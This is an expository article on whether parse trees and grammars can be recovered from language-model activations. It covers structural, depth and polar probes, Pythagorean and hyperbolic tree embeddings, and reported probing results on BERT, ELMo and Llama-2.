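# Recovering Trees and Grammars from Language-Model Representations

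## Trees, grammars and what it means to recover one

The words in a sentence group into phrases, and those phrases group into larger phrases. Linguists draw this nesting as a tree, and they write a grammar to describe all the trees that a language allows. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, without being given any trees or grammars. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether such models form something like a tree anyway, and whether one can recover it from the vectors (long lists of numbers) that a model computes for each word.

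The question belongs to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. It also matters in practice, because anyone who hopes to monitor a model through its internal vectors has to know when a structure found there affects what the model does, and when a plot fails to show a structure that is there.

### Two kinds of parse tree

Take the sentence "the cat hears a mouse". A constituency tree groups its words into phrases. "The cat" and "a mouse" are noun phrases (NP), "hears a mouse" is a verb phrase (VP), and the whole is a sentence (S):

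```
            S
        /       \
      NP          VP
     /  \        /  \
   Det   N      V    NP
    |    |      |   /  \
   the  cat  hears Det  N
                    |   |
                    a  mouse
```

The leaves of the tree are words, and every node above them is a phrase or a word class, such as determiner (Det). Linguists justify the groupings by how words behave together. For example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in the textbook chapter *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* that "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before "arrive", but "from" alone cannot.

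A dependency tree has no phrase nodes. Each edge links a word directly to the word it depends on, its head:

```
       hears
      /     \
    cat     mouse
     |        |
    the       a
```

The verb is the root, "cat" is its subject, "mouse" is its object, and each article depends on its noun. In *Dependency Parsing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the formal conditions for such a tree: the root has no head, every other word has exactly one head, and a single path leads from the root to each word.

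Tree distance is the number of edges on the path between two nodes, and it often differs from distance in the text. "Hears" and "a" are adjacent in the sentence but two edges apart in the dependency tree, while "hears" and "mouse" are two words apart but joined by a single edge. Such mismatches let a researcher distinguish a model that tracks syntax from one that tracks only word order. Tree distance also depends on the type of tree. In the constituency tree above, both pairs are five edges apart.

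The reference trees come from treebanks, which are collections of sentences with a parse tree for each. Annotators usually make treebanks by correcting the output of an automatic parser. The largest open project for dependency trees, Universal Dependencies, has almost 200 treebanks in more than 100 languages and uses 37 relations. Treebanks follow annotation conventions and contain some errors. Jurafsky and Martin note that the most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from constituency trees, a method that can only produce trees without crossing edges. "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late" needs a crossing edge from "flight" to "late", so the conversion gets it wrong. A score against a treebank measures agreement with its annotations, so a perfect score would require reproducing its errors.

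### Grammars that generate text

A context-free grammar produces sentences by rewriting symbols. It has four parts: a set of terminals (the words), a set of nonterminals (hidden symbols such as NP, which never appear in the finished text), a start symbol, and rules that each rewrite one nonterminal as a string of symbols. A probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, attaches a probability to every rule, and the probabilities of all the rules for any one nonterminal sum to 1. Here is a toy example:

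```
S  → NP VP             1.0
NP → Det N             0.9
NP → Det N that VP     0.1
VP → V NP              0.7
VP → V                 0.3
```

A small lexicon rewrites Det as "the" (probability 0.6) or "a" (0.4), N as "cat" or "mouse" (0.5 each), and V as "hears" or "hunts" (0.5 each).

To generate a string, start from S and keep rewriting. S becomes NP VP. The NP becomes Det N, and then "the cat". The VP becomes V NP, the V becomes "hears", and the remaining NP becomes Det N and then "a mouse". The record of these choices is exactly the constituency tree drawn above. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in it:

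1.0 × (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5) × (0.7 × 0.5) × (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.017

The first bracket covers "the cat", the second covers the choice of verb phrase and "hears", and the last covers "a mouse". A noun phrase can contain a verb phrase, which can contain another noun phrase, so the grammar is recursive and its sentences have no maximum length.

In this toy language every string has one tree, but an English sentence can have several. *Statistical Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "Book the dinner flight", which can mean booking a flight that serves dinner or, absurdly, booking a flight on behalf of the dinner. Its sample grammar gives the sensible tree a probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the absurd one 6.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a parser that picks the more probable tree picks the right one. The probability of the string is the sum of the probabilities of its trees, which the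 inside algorithm computes without listing them.

A grammar also predicts the next word, which is why trees might be useful to a language model. In the toy language, the openings "the cat hears a mouse" and "the cat that hears a mouse" end in the same three words. After the first, the sentence ends with probability 0.9. After the second, it cannot end because "the cat" still lacks its main verb, and the next word is a verb with probability 0.9. A model that used only the last three words would make the same prediction for both.

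Good prediction does not show which tree a model has. Replacing the rule NP → Det N that VP with two rules, NP → Det N R and R → that VP, and giving R's only rule probability 1, produces a grammar that generates the same strings with the same probabilities but whose trees have an extra node. Linguists call two grammars weakly equivalent when they generate the same strings, and strongly equivalent when they also assign the same trees. Output alone can establish only weak equivalence, so a researcher who wants to know the tree has to look inside the model.

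Recovering a grammar also requires more than recovering a tree, because a grammar's symbols and rules have to hold across all sentences, not just one. With natural text, nobody has the true rules to check against, and a simple PCFG fits English badly. It expands an NP with the same probabilities wherever the NP appears, but in the Switchboard corpus of telephone conversations, 91% of subjects are pronouns, compared with only 34% of objects. Many researchers therefore train small models on text from a grammar that they wrote themselves. Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) explain in *Unraveling Syntax* that these models take little compute to train and that the researcher has exact access to the process that generated every string.

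### What a transformer does to a word

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table gives each token a starting vector, called its embedding, and the model adds information about the token's position. Each token then has a running vector called the residual stream. *Transformers*, a chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), describes every component as reading from this stream and adding its result back in.

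Attention is the component that moves information between tokens. For the token at position i, it compares that token's vector with the vector at each position j up to and including i, turns the match scores into weights α that sum to 1, and takes a weighted sum:

aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ xⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i

Real models first multiply the vectors by learned matrices and run many such "heads" in parallel, each with its own matrices. A small feedforward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Attention and the feedforward network together make one layer, and a model may stack 12 to 96 layers or more. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys" rather than the nearer "cabinet". Information about "keys" can reach the place where the model predicts the verb through attention.

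An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer. In a left-to-right model, it depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation for "cat" in the toy sentence cannot record which verb came next. Models such as BERT, which use the words on both sides, do not have this limit.

### Probes, projections and principal components

A probe is a small model that a researcher trains to predict a property from a language model's activations. The property might be a word's class, its depth in the parse tree, or the tree distance between two words. The researcher runs sentences through the language model, which stays fixed, and stores the activations, then fits the probe on some of the sentences and tests it on the rest. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) stresses that the test score depends on the probe and the probing data as well as on the language model and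 its training data.

Many probes use a linear projection, a map to fewer dimensions in which each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Such a projection usually loses information. In a shadow on a wall, which is a linear projection from three dimensions to two, points that are far apart in the room can fall on the same spot.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is one way to choose the weights. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The two-dimensional scatter plots common in interpretability papers often show the first two of these components. PCA uses only the variance in the activations and no information about the tree. A probe is fitted to known answers, so it can find quite different directions in the same activations.

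### Four claims in one word

"Recovering" a tree from a language model can mean that a trained probe can decode it, that the activations have a tree-like geometric layout, that the model uses the tree, or that a person can see it in a plot. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often conflate them. For example, a plot can show no visible tree even when the other three claims are true.

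Decoding requires the least evidence. The probe must do well on sentences outside its training set, and clearly better than a baseline that measures how well the probe could do by itself. In a simple example from Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods, a linear probe predicts "negative sentiment" from a layer-8 activation for "This movie was terrible" with 98% confidence. The activation contains this information, but the model may not use it.

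The geometric claim is about how the vectors lie relative to one another. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, state the best-known version, which comes from work on BERT with the structural probe. For words i and j with activations tᵢ and tⱼ, one fixed linear map M gives

‖Mtᵢ − Mtⱼ‖² ≈ tree distance between i and j

A tree could be decodable without such a layout. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that packs a whole binary tree into one vector. It multiplies the left child's vector by one fixed matrix and the right child's by another, adds the results to get the parent's vector, and repeats this up to the root. Someone who knew the two matrices could recover a small tree from the root vector, even if the distances between word vectors did not match the tree. They had not found this scheme in a real network, but it shows that success with a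 flexible probe does not establish a geometry.

To show that a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene. The standard method is ablation, which removes part of the activations and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses Harding's (2023) criteria, which separately require that the activations carry information about the property and that the system use that information to perform its task. The first condition can hold without the second in ordinary cases. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that copies information about the previous token into the current token's vector. A probe might then detect toxic text from the copy while the model's next word depends mostly on the original, so editing the direction that the probe found would have little effect on that word.

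A failed probe is also weak evidence that a model lacks a tree, because computation can happen without leaving a readable pattern. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating on data while they stay encrypted.

Plots can also fail simply because something the network computes accounts for little of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues give a clear example. They trained a small multi-layer perceptron, a plain stack of layers much simpler than a language model, to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of binary inputs. One answer was easy, a simple linear function of the inputs, and the other was hard, a complicated nonlinear function. The network got both right on every held-out example, and it computed both from its second-to-last layer with the same kind of linear step. Yet the easy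 answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the top principal components, the points clustered cleanly by the easy answer, and the hard answer had no clear influence on their positions.

The plot missed the hard answer even though a linear readout could decode it and the network's output depended on it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) concludes more generally that PCA prioritizes high-variance features. Variance is a poor guide to importance here because it partly reflects the order of learning. When the researchers trained the network on the hard question first, the gap in variance narrowed. Neither answer was a tree, but a tree that accounts for little of the variance would vanish from the plot in the same way. Trees with many branches are also hard to plot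 because two dimensions give them too little room.

Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, tested the claims one at a time. They gave language models small binary trees with shuffled labels and asked for the path from one node to another. They collected the activations for the nodes in each answer, kept the ten largest principal components (about 90% of the variance in most layers), and trained linear probes to predict the distance between nodes and their depth. The probes beat a baseline with shuffled nodes. The distance probes also generalized well to deeper trees than those in training, but the depth probes did so only weakly, with a correlation of about 0.2 to 0.3. To test whether a 14-billion-parameter model used this information, they deleted the six dimensions they had found with the probes. Accuracy on problems the model had solved fell by roughly as much as when they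 deleted the six largest principal components of its reasoning text.

Their paper also plots the nodes of one tree, which spread out by depth. The axes are the first two principal components of the subspace the probes selected, where a tree is much easier to see than in the raw activations. The plot fairly represents what the probes found, but it does not show that someone who ran PCA on the raw activations, without probes or labels, would have noticed a tree.

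## How a tree can be laid out in a vector space

To find a tree in a model's activations, a researcher needs some idea of how vectors could represent one. For almost every tree, the obvious layout is impossible in Euclidean space (ordinary flat space), however many dimensions the space has. That layout would make each node a point and set the straight-line distance between any two points equal to the tree distance between their nodes.

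### Why exact copies fail

Four nodes are enough to show this. Take a centre R with three leaves A, B and C:

```
      A
      |
      R
     / \
    B   C
```

Each leaf is one edge from R, and any two leaves are two edges apart. Suppose points in space match these distances exactly. Then R is 1 away from both A and B, while A and B are 2 apart. A triangle with sides 1, 1 and 2 is flat, so R must be the midpoint of A and B, and B = 2R − A. The same reasoning for A and C gives C = 2R − A. B and C are therefore the same point, although they should be 2 apart.

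This proof appears in the appendix to *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, by Coenen, Reif and colleagues at Google (2019). It shows that a tree cannot be copied exactly if any node has three or more neighbours, which leaves only chains. The dependency tree of "the cat hears a mouse" is a chain (the–cat–hears–mouse–a), so its words could sit at equal intervals along a line. Adding the adverb "often" before the verb gives "hears" a third neighbour, and the tree can no longer be copied exactly.

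### Squaring the distance

Coenen and colleagues wanted to explain why the structural probe had found a match between tree distance and *squared* distance in BERT. They defined a Pythagorean embedding as a placement f of the nodes such that, for every pair of nodes x and y,

‖f(x) − f(y)‖² = d(x, y)

where d is tree distance. Every tree has one, and it is easy to build. Put the root at the origin. Give each edge its own direction, perpendicular to the directions of all the other edges. Then place each node one unit away from its parent along the direction of the edge that joins them. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, so the construction uses n − 1 dimensions.

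If the path between two nodes has m edges, getting from one node's point to the other's takes m unit steps, all at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between the points is therefore 1 + 1 + … + 1 = m.

For example, "the cat often hears mice" has this dependency tree:

```
          hears
        /   |   \
     cat  often  mice
      |
     the
```

Its four edges need four dimensions:

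| Word | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| hears | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| cat | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| often | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| mice | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| the | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

"The" is placed one step from "cat" in the fourth direction. The squared distance between "the" and "mice" is 1² + 0² + 1² + 1² = 3, which matches the three edges on the path the–cat–hears–mice. "Cat" and "often" are next to each other in the sentence, but their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2, which matches the two edges between them in the tree.

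The squared-distance rule fixes the distance between every pair of points, so any two Pythagorean embeddings of the same tree can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The edges are always mutually perpendicular, so an exact embedding needs one dimension per edge, or 19 dimensions for a 20-word sentence.

The layout keeps the order of tree distances but compresses the long ones. Two words 16 edges apart in the tree are only four times as far apart in space as two words joined by one edge, because each edge on the longer path runs along a new dimension.

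Coenen and colleagues show that no power of the distance smaller than the square works for every tree. Consider a star, a centre with k leaves, and place the centre at the origin and the leaves at unit distance from it. However the leaves are arranged, some pair has a squared distance of at most 2 + 2/(k − 1), because there is a limit to how far k directions can all point away from one another. A rule with power p needs every pair of leaves to have a squared distance of 2^(2/p), which is more than 2 whenever p is less than 2, so a star with enough leaves breaks the rule. This takes three leaves for p = 1, as in the proof above, and five for p = 1.5. Powers above 2 always work, but they knew of no simple description of the resulting shapes.

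The construction also handles edges of unequal length. An edge of length w gets a step of length √w, so the squared length of the step is w. *Kernel of Partition Paths* (2026) does the same for decision trees, which sort inputs by asking a series of questions. Each node below the root gets a coordinate, and an input has a nonzero value there only if it passes through that node. The squared distance between the vectors of two inputs then equals the weighted length of the path between them in the tree.

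The theorem doesn't determine which direction goes with which edge. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss the possibility that in BERT the direction encodes the type of relation, so that, for example, all adjectives differ from their nouns by a similar vector. That would be useful to a model, but it conflicts with the exact layout whenever a sentence uses a relation twice. In "the cat hears a mouse", both articles would differ from their nouns by the same vector. Subtracting the position of "a" from that of "the" cancels this vector, so the articles would be at a squared distance of 2, the same as "cat" and "mouse", instead of their tree distance of 4.

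### Random directions do almost as well

A neural network has no obvious way to reserve a perpendicular direction for every edge of every sentence, but it may not need to, because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The larger version of BERT has activations with 1,024 dimensions. In a space of that size, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.03, compared with 0 for a right angle.

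Coenen and colleagues use this fact to define a random branch embedding. The root again goes at the origin, and each child goes at its parent's position plus a random vector. Each of the vector's d coordinates comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/d, which makes its length close to 1. For two nodes m edges apart, the difference between their positions is a sum or difference of m such vectors. Its squared length has mean m, as in the exact version, and standard deviation

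m √(2/d)

In 1,024 dimensions the typical error is about 4% of the tree distance, so words six edges apart have a squared distance of about 6 ± 0.3. In 50 dimensions the error is 20%. These errors follow from the distribution stated in the paper, which gives a different standard deviation from the formula printed there.

In the random version, a network can place a word using only the position of the word's parent, to which it adds a new vector, regardless of which directions the rest of the sentence has used. Trees with more than d + 1 nodes, which have no exact Pythagorean embedding in d dimensions, can still have an approximate one. However, a large tree has many pairs of nodes, and some of them will have errors well above the typical size.

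### How much distortion a tree needs

Long before language models existed, mathematicians studied how closely plain, unsquared distances can match the distances in a tree when an exact match is impossible. The usual measure is distortion. Each pair of nodes has a ratio of its distance in space to its distance in the tree, and distortion is the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. A distortion of 1 means the distances match exactly, up to a change of scale.

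By this measure, the Pythagorean embedding is mediocre. Its ratio for nodes m edges apart is √m/m = 1/√m, so its distortion is the square root of the length of the longest path in the tree. A binary tree ten levels deep has leaves up to 20 edges apart, so its distortion is about 4.5. For a tree 1,000 levels deep, it is about 45.

*The Metrical Interpretation of Superreflexivity in Banach Spaces* (Bourgain, 1986) gives a much better layout for binary trees. It also assigns every node its own perpendicular direction but changes the weights. A node's position has weight 1 in its own direction, √2 in its parent's, √3 in its grandparent's, and so on up the tree. Take two nodes at the same level whose paths split a levels above them. Their squared distance is 2(1 + 2 + … + a) = a(a + 1), so their distance is roughly a, which is proportional to their tree distance of 2a.

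The drawback is that edges deep in the tree get longer, because moving down one level changes the weight of every ancestor. The length grows very slowly with depth. In a tree ten levels deep, the longest edge has length 1.25 and the distortion is at most about 2.5. In a tree 1,000 levels deep, these figures rise to only 1.65 and about 3.3.

Bourgain also proved that no layout can do much better. Any layout of a binary tree with J levels in Euclidean space has distortion of at least a constant times √(log J), even with unlimited dimensions. *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees* (Linial and Saks, 2003) gives a two-page proof that extends the midpoint argument to all scales. The proof uses forks. A fork consists of a node u, a node v below it, and two nodes w and w′ on different branches below v, with v halfway along the path from u to each of them. If v were also at the midpoint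 in space, w and w′ would coincide, as B and C did, so the path has to bend at v to keep them apart.

The proof then limits the total bending of a path. Suppose no edge is longer than 1, and follow a path of J edges from the root to a leaf. Linial and Saks measure the bend between two nodes on the path by how far their halfway node lies from the midpoint in space, relative to the length of the stretch. The squared bends over all stretches whose length is a power of two sum to at most J. There are about J log J such stretches, so the average squared bend is at most of order 1/log J. Some fork must therefore be nearly straight on both sides, and its two ends are too close together by a factor of order √(log J).

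Linial and Saks cite another proof by Jiří Matoušek, who also showed that every tree with n nodes, binary or not, can be embedded in Euclidean space with distortion of order at most √(log log n). This bound grows so slowly that, given enough dimensions, distortion is a minor problem for any tree a sentence could have. Trees are also easier to embed than most other structures. According to a published summary of *Low distortion Euclidean embeddings of trees*, an arbitrary set of n points with distances between them can need distortion of order log n.

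### Why the plane is too small

Distortion is much greater in two dimensions. *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* (Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues, 2003) proves that every tree with n nodes and edges of equal length fits in the plane with distortion of order √n, and that some trees require distortion of that order.

A star again gives the lower bound. If the drawing is scaled so that no distance shrinks, the n − 1 leaves are at least 2 apart, so discs of radius 1 around them do not overlap. If the distortion is D, every leaf is within D of the centre, so all the discs fit inside a disc of radius D + 1. Comparing areas gives (D + 1)² ≥ n − 1. A star with 10,000 leaves therefore has a distortion of at least 99 in the plane. The same argument with volumes gives at least 20.5 in three dimensions but only 1.5 in ten.

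For the upper bound, Babilon and colleagues draw the tree in a wedge that opens upwards from the root. Each subtree gets a share of the angle in proportion to its number of nodes, and successive levels are 2√n apart. They then raise each node by between 0 and √n, so that nodes crowded together on one level are at different heights. Matoušek had conjectured that every tree can be embedded in d dimensions with distortion n^(1/d), which is what a star needs. The construction confirmed the conjecture in the plane for edges of equal length, but they left higher dimensions and unequal edges open.

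Trees with few branches at each node have the same problem once they are deep enough. *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (Rawal and Vishwanath, 2026) shows that the crowding affects distant leaves as well as siblings. A binary tree 20 levels deep has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate subtrees halfway down. If all its leaves must fit in a disc, two of these subtrees must have leaves within about 1/32 of the disc's radius of each other (ignoring constants), even though the path between those leaves is at least 20 edges long. In k dimensions, the exponent in this bound depends on depth divided by k, so the same tree can avoid this crowding in 1,024 dimensions.

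Their paper also concludes that a function that reads the tree from such a layout must change very sharply over a tiny distance to give different answers for the two colliding leaves, and that the usual training methods discourage such functions.

### The hyperbolic plane

The hyperbolic plane is a surface with constant negative curvature, which means that it curves like a saddle at every point. Moving away from any point, one finds much more room than in the flat plane. With the standard unit of length, a circle of radius r has circumference 2π sinh r and encloses an area of 2π(cosh r − 1). Both grow roughly as eʳ, whereas the area of a flat disc grows only as r². The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth:

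| Radius or depth | Leaves of a binary tree | Area of flat disc | Area of hyperbolic disc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 79 | 460 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 314 | 69,000 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1,257 | 1.5 billion |

Laying out a tree takes the right distances as well as enough room, and the shortest paths in the hyperbolic plane behave like paths in a tree. In a tree, the path between two siblings passes through their parent. De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, point out that the shortest hyperbolic path between two points far from the centre is almost as long as the detour through the centre. For two points at distance r from the centre in perpendicular directions, the direct route in the flat plane is always 71% of the detour. In the hyperbolic plane it is 76% for r = 1, 93% for r = 5 and 97% for r = 10, and it is never more than about 0.7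 units shorter than the detour.

Sarkar (2011), in *Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane*, turned this into a construction for any finite tree. Each child of the root gets its own cone-shaped region, and the cones do not overlap. Each child again has enough room around it to give its own children separate cones, and so on down the tree. If the cones are a fixed angle apart, a path loses at most a fixed length ν at each node it passes through. Sarkar then lengthens every edge by the same factor until ν is negligible compared with the edges. For any ε above zero, edges longer than ν(1 + ε)/ε keep the distortion at or below 1 + ε.

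Lengthening all the edges helps in the hyperbolic plane because the plane has a built-in length scale, so a larger tree benefits more from the curvature. It would not help in the flat plane, where a larger copy of a drawing has the same proportions.

Hyperbolic layouts can require very precise coordinates. For a binary tree and a distortion of 1.1, De Sa and colleagues' formula gives edges about 14 units long, so a tree ten levels deep extends more than 140 units from its root. The usual coordinates map the hyperbolic plane into a disc, with distant points extremely close to the rim, and storing a distance of r takes roughly r bits. For WordNet, a large database of words arranged from general to specific, they needed almost 500 bits per number in two dimensions. Using ten dimensions reduced this to 32 bits, a standard size for a number on a computer. They also proved that some trees with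 long paths need high precision in any hyperbolic layout.

Coenen and colleagues suggest Pythagorean embeddings as a simpler alternative to hyperbolic geometry. These need many dimensions but little precision, which suits a transformer because the larger version of BERT has 1,024 dimensions for each token, and sentences rarely have more than a few dozen words.

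## Reading a dependency tree out of word vectors

A model's activations encode a word's meaning, its position and much else besides syntax. If they also contain something like a Pythagorean embedding of the dependency tree, it probably takes up only some of their dimensions. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019), is a method for finding those dimensions. Most later syntax probes modify it.

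### From vectors to a tree

For a sentence of n words, the probe takes one activation hᵢ per word, all from the same layer. If the model splits a word into several tokens, hᵢ is the average of their activations.

The probe itself is a single matrix B with k rows and m columns, where m is the number of dimensions in an activation. Multiplying an activation by B gives a point with k coordinates. The probe's prediction for the tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their points:

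d_B(i, j) = ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better in practice, and the Pythagorean embedding later explained why. The same B must work for every sentence. Directions in the activations that B maps to zero don't affect the prediction, so B can discard information that is irrelevant to the tree.

To fit B, the researcher needs sentences with known trees. Gradient descent, which improves the matrix in many small steps, adjusts B to minimize

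Σ (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)|

where d_T is the true tree distance, the inner sum covers all pairs of words in a sentence, and the outer sum covers all sentences. Dividing by n², the number of pairs, stops long sentences from dominating. The loss includes words at opposite ends of the tree as well as words that share an edge, so a good fit requires the whole layout to be right.

After training, the probe predicts the distance between each pair of words in a new sentence. The researcher turns these distances into a tree by finding the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n words with the smallest total distance. One way to find it is to go through the pairs from nearest to farthest and link each pair unless a chain of earlier links already connects the two words.

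Take "cats often hear mice". The verb is the root and the other three words depend on it, so "hear" is one edge from each of them, and they are two edges from one another. Suppose that a trained probe gives the distances below (the numbers are invented, and the true tree distances are in brackets):

| | often | hear | mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 1.9 (2) | 1.2 (1) | 2.3 (2) |
| often | | 0.8 (1) | 2.1 (2) |
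| hear | | | 1.1 (1) |

The six errors add up to 1.0. The loss counts each pair in both orders and divides by 4² = 16, so this sentence would contribute 2.0/16 = 0.125.

The nearest pair is often–hear at 0.8, followed by hear–mice at 1.1 and cats–hear at 1.2. These three links connect all four words, so the procedure stops with the correct tree:

```
        hear
      /   |   \
  cats  often  mice
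```

UUAS, the share of true edges that the recovered tree contains, is 3 out of 3. Only the order of the distances matters here, so halving them all would give the same tree. If the probe had put "cats" and "often" 1.0 apart instead of 1.9, the procedure would link often–hear, cats–often and hear–mice. It would skip cats–hear because "often" already connects "cats" to "hear", and UUAS would drop to 2 out of 3. This wrong tree links each word to the next one in the text, so a method that ignores syntax could score just as well on this sentence.

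Because UUAS scores only edges, Hewitt and Manning also measured how well the predicted distances ranked all the words. For each word, they computed the Spearman correlation between its true and predicted distances to the rest of the sentence. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings match and about 0 if they are unrelated. They averaged the results over sentences of 5 to 50 words, giving each length equal weight.

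### The depth probe

The recovered tree has no root, so it does not show which word in each pair depends on the other. Hewitt and Manning fitted a separate matrix to predict a word's depth, which is its number of edges from the root:

‖Bhᵢ‖² ≈ depth of word i

In the example, "hear" has depth 0 and the other words have depth 1. The word with the smallest predicted depth is the predicted root. Once the root is known, every edge has a direction, because dependencies point away from the root.

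This geometric claim differs from the one about distance. Adding the same vector to every activation would leave the predicted distances unchanged but would change the predicted depths, which are measured from the origin. A perfect depth probe would map the root of every sentence to the origin.

### What the 2019 experiment found

Hewitt and Manning used the Penn Treebank's collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, with its phrase structures converted to dependency trees. They probed two sizes of BERT and ELMo, an older model that processes a sentence one word at a time in both directions. For comparison, they included four baselines that might help a parser but should not contain trees:

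- a chain that links each word to the next
- ELMo's word embeddings, before the model adds any context
- the same embeddings, mixed with those of the other words by weights that halve with each word of distance
- the same embeddings, passed through a network of ELMo's type with random, untrained weights

The table gives UUAS and correct roots in percent, with the Spearman correlations for distance and depth:

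| Source of the vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation | Correct root | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of neighbouring words | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo embeddings without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Embeddings mixed by distance | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained network | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
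| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

At 82.5%, the probe gets about 16 of the 19 edges in a 20-word sentence right. A baseline that simply links neighbouring words recovers almost half the edges. A probe on an untrained network scores another 11 points higher, mostly by deviating slightly from that chain, and the best layer of BERT-large scores about 23 points above the untrained network. Since the probe has the same form in both cases, this last difference comes from what BERT learned in training.

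Without context, the root is easier to find than the rest of the tree. ELMo's non-contextual word embeddings identify the root in 54% of sentences, probably because it is usually a verb and a word's embedding indicates its part of speech.

The scores in the table come from square matrices, which can use every dimension of the activations. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in B, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128 rows, although the activations had 768 or 1,024 dimensions. All three models needed about the same number of rows. For BERT-large, B has 65,536 adjustable numbers with 64 rows, compared with about a million when it is square.

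Hewitt and Manning acknowledged that a deep network trained on the same activations would almost certainly parse better. They kept the probe simple to test whether one linear map could make distances match the tree throughout a sentence. Predicting distances also avoids some disputes among linguists about which of two words is the head, since an edge has the same length in either direction.

### Adding labels

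A full dependency parse also names each relation, such as subject or object. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, added labels with a second matrix, L. Since no word has more than one head, the probe can attach the label to the dependent word:

p(relation r for word i) = softmax(Lhᵢ)ᵣ

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1. L has one output for each relation in Universal Dependencies, including "root".

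The tree starts with the word most likely to be the root. The probe then repeatedly adds the unused word closest to any word in the tree, points the edge towards the new word, and gives the edge its most probable label. In the example, it would start from "hear", then add "often" as an adverbial modifier, "mice" as an object and "cats" as a subject.

The researchers tested this probe, DepProbe, on treebanks in 13 languages, using a multilingual version of BERT. They measured the labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words given both the correct head and the correct label. When trained and tested on the same language, DepProbe averaged 60% on LAS and 67% when only the head had to be right. A full parser that also adjusted BERT's weights reached 88% and 91% on the same two measures. The parser had 183 million trainable parameters, while DepProbe had 127,000.

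An earlier probe by Kulmizev and colleagues (2020), which combined the distance and depth matrices, was about 3 points better than DepProbe at finding heads but gave no labels. DepProbe's scores also predicted which of two treebanks in other languages would be better for training the full parser, and were right 94% of the time.

DepProbe's labels provide little evidence about the geometry of relations, because L is applied to one word at a time. The word "the" is nearly always a determiner, for example, so a probe can label its edge from the word alone.

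### Reading relations from angles

It is also hard to distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat" with the structural probe, because both nouns are one edge from the verb and distance does not show which is the subject. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that the direction from one word to another might contain this information.

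Their polar probe still uses one matrix B and squared distances. For two words joined by an edge, it also considers the vector between their points, B(hᵢ − hⱼ). The training objective adds a term that compares these vectors for pairs of edges e and e′:

average of (cos(e, e′) − t)², where t = 1 if the relations have the same type and 0 otherwise

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Training therefore pulls all subject edges towards one direction, all object edges towards another, and so on, while the original loss keeps the distances close to those in the tree. The researchers gave the angular term ten times the weight of the distance term.

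After training, the sum of the vectors for each type of relation gives a typical direction V for that type. The probe assigns a new edge e the type whose V has the largest |cos(e, V)|, and the sign of the cosine shows which word is the head.

The polar probe was also tested on the English Web Treebank, a collection of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. At layer 16 of each model, it had an LAS of 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, the last two being left-to-right models with about 7 billion parameters. Across the layers of Llama-2-7B, the polar probe's LAS was around 90% higher than the structural probe's, and their UUAS was about the same. The polar probe did best with 128 dimensions.

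Another test measured how well angles alone could separate relations, by counting how often the cosine was larger for two edges of the same type than for two edges of different types. This was true 95% of the time with the polar probe, 80% with the raw activations and 74% with the structural probe, which evidently discards some information about relations that the activations contain. For a model with random weights, the polar probe was at chance, 50%.

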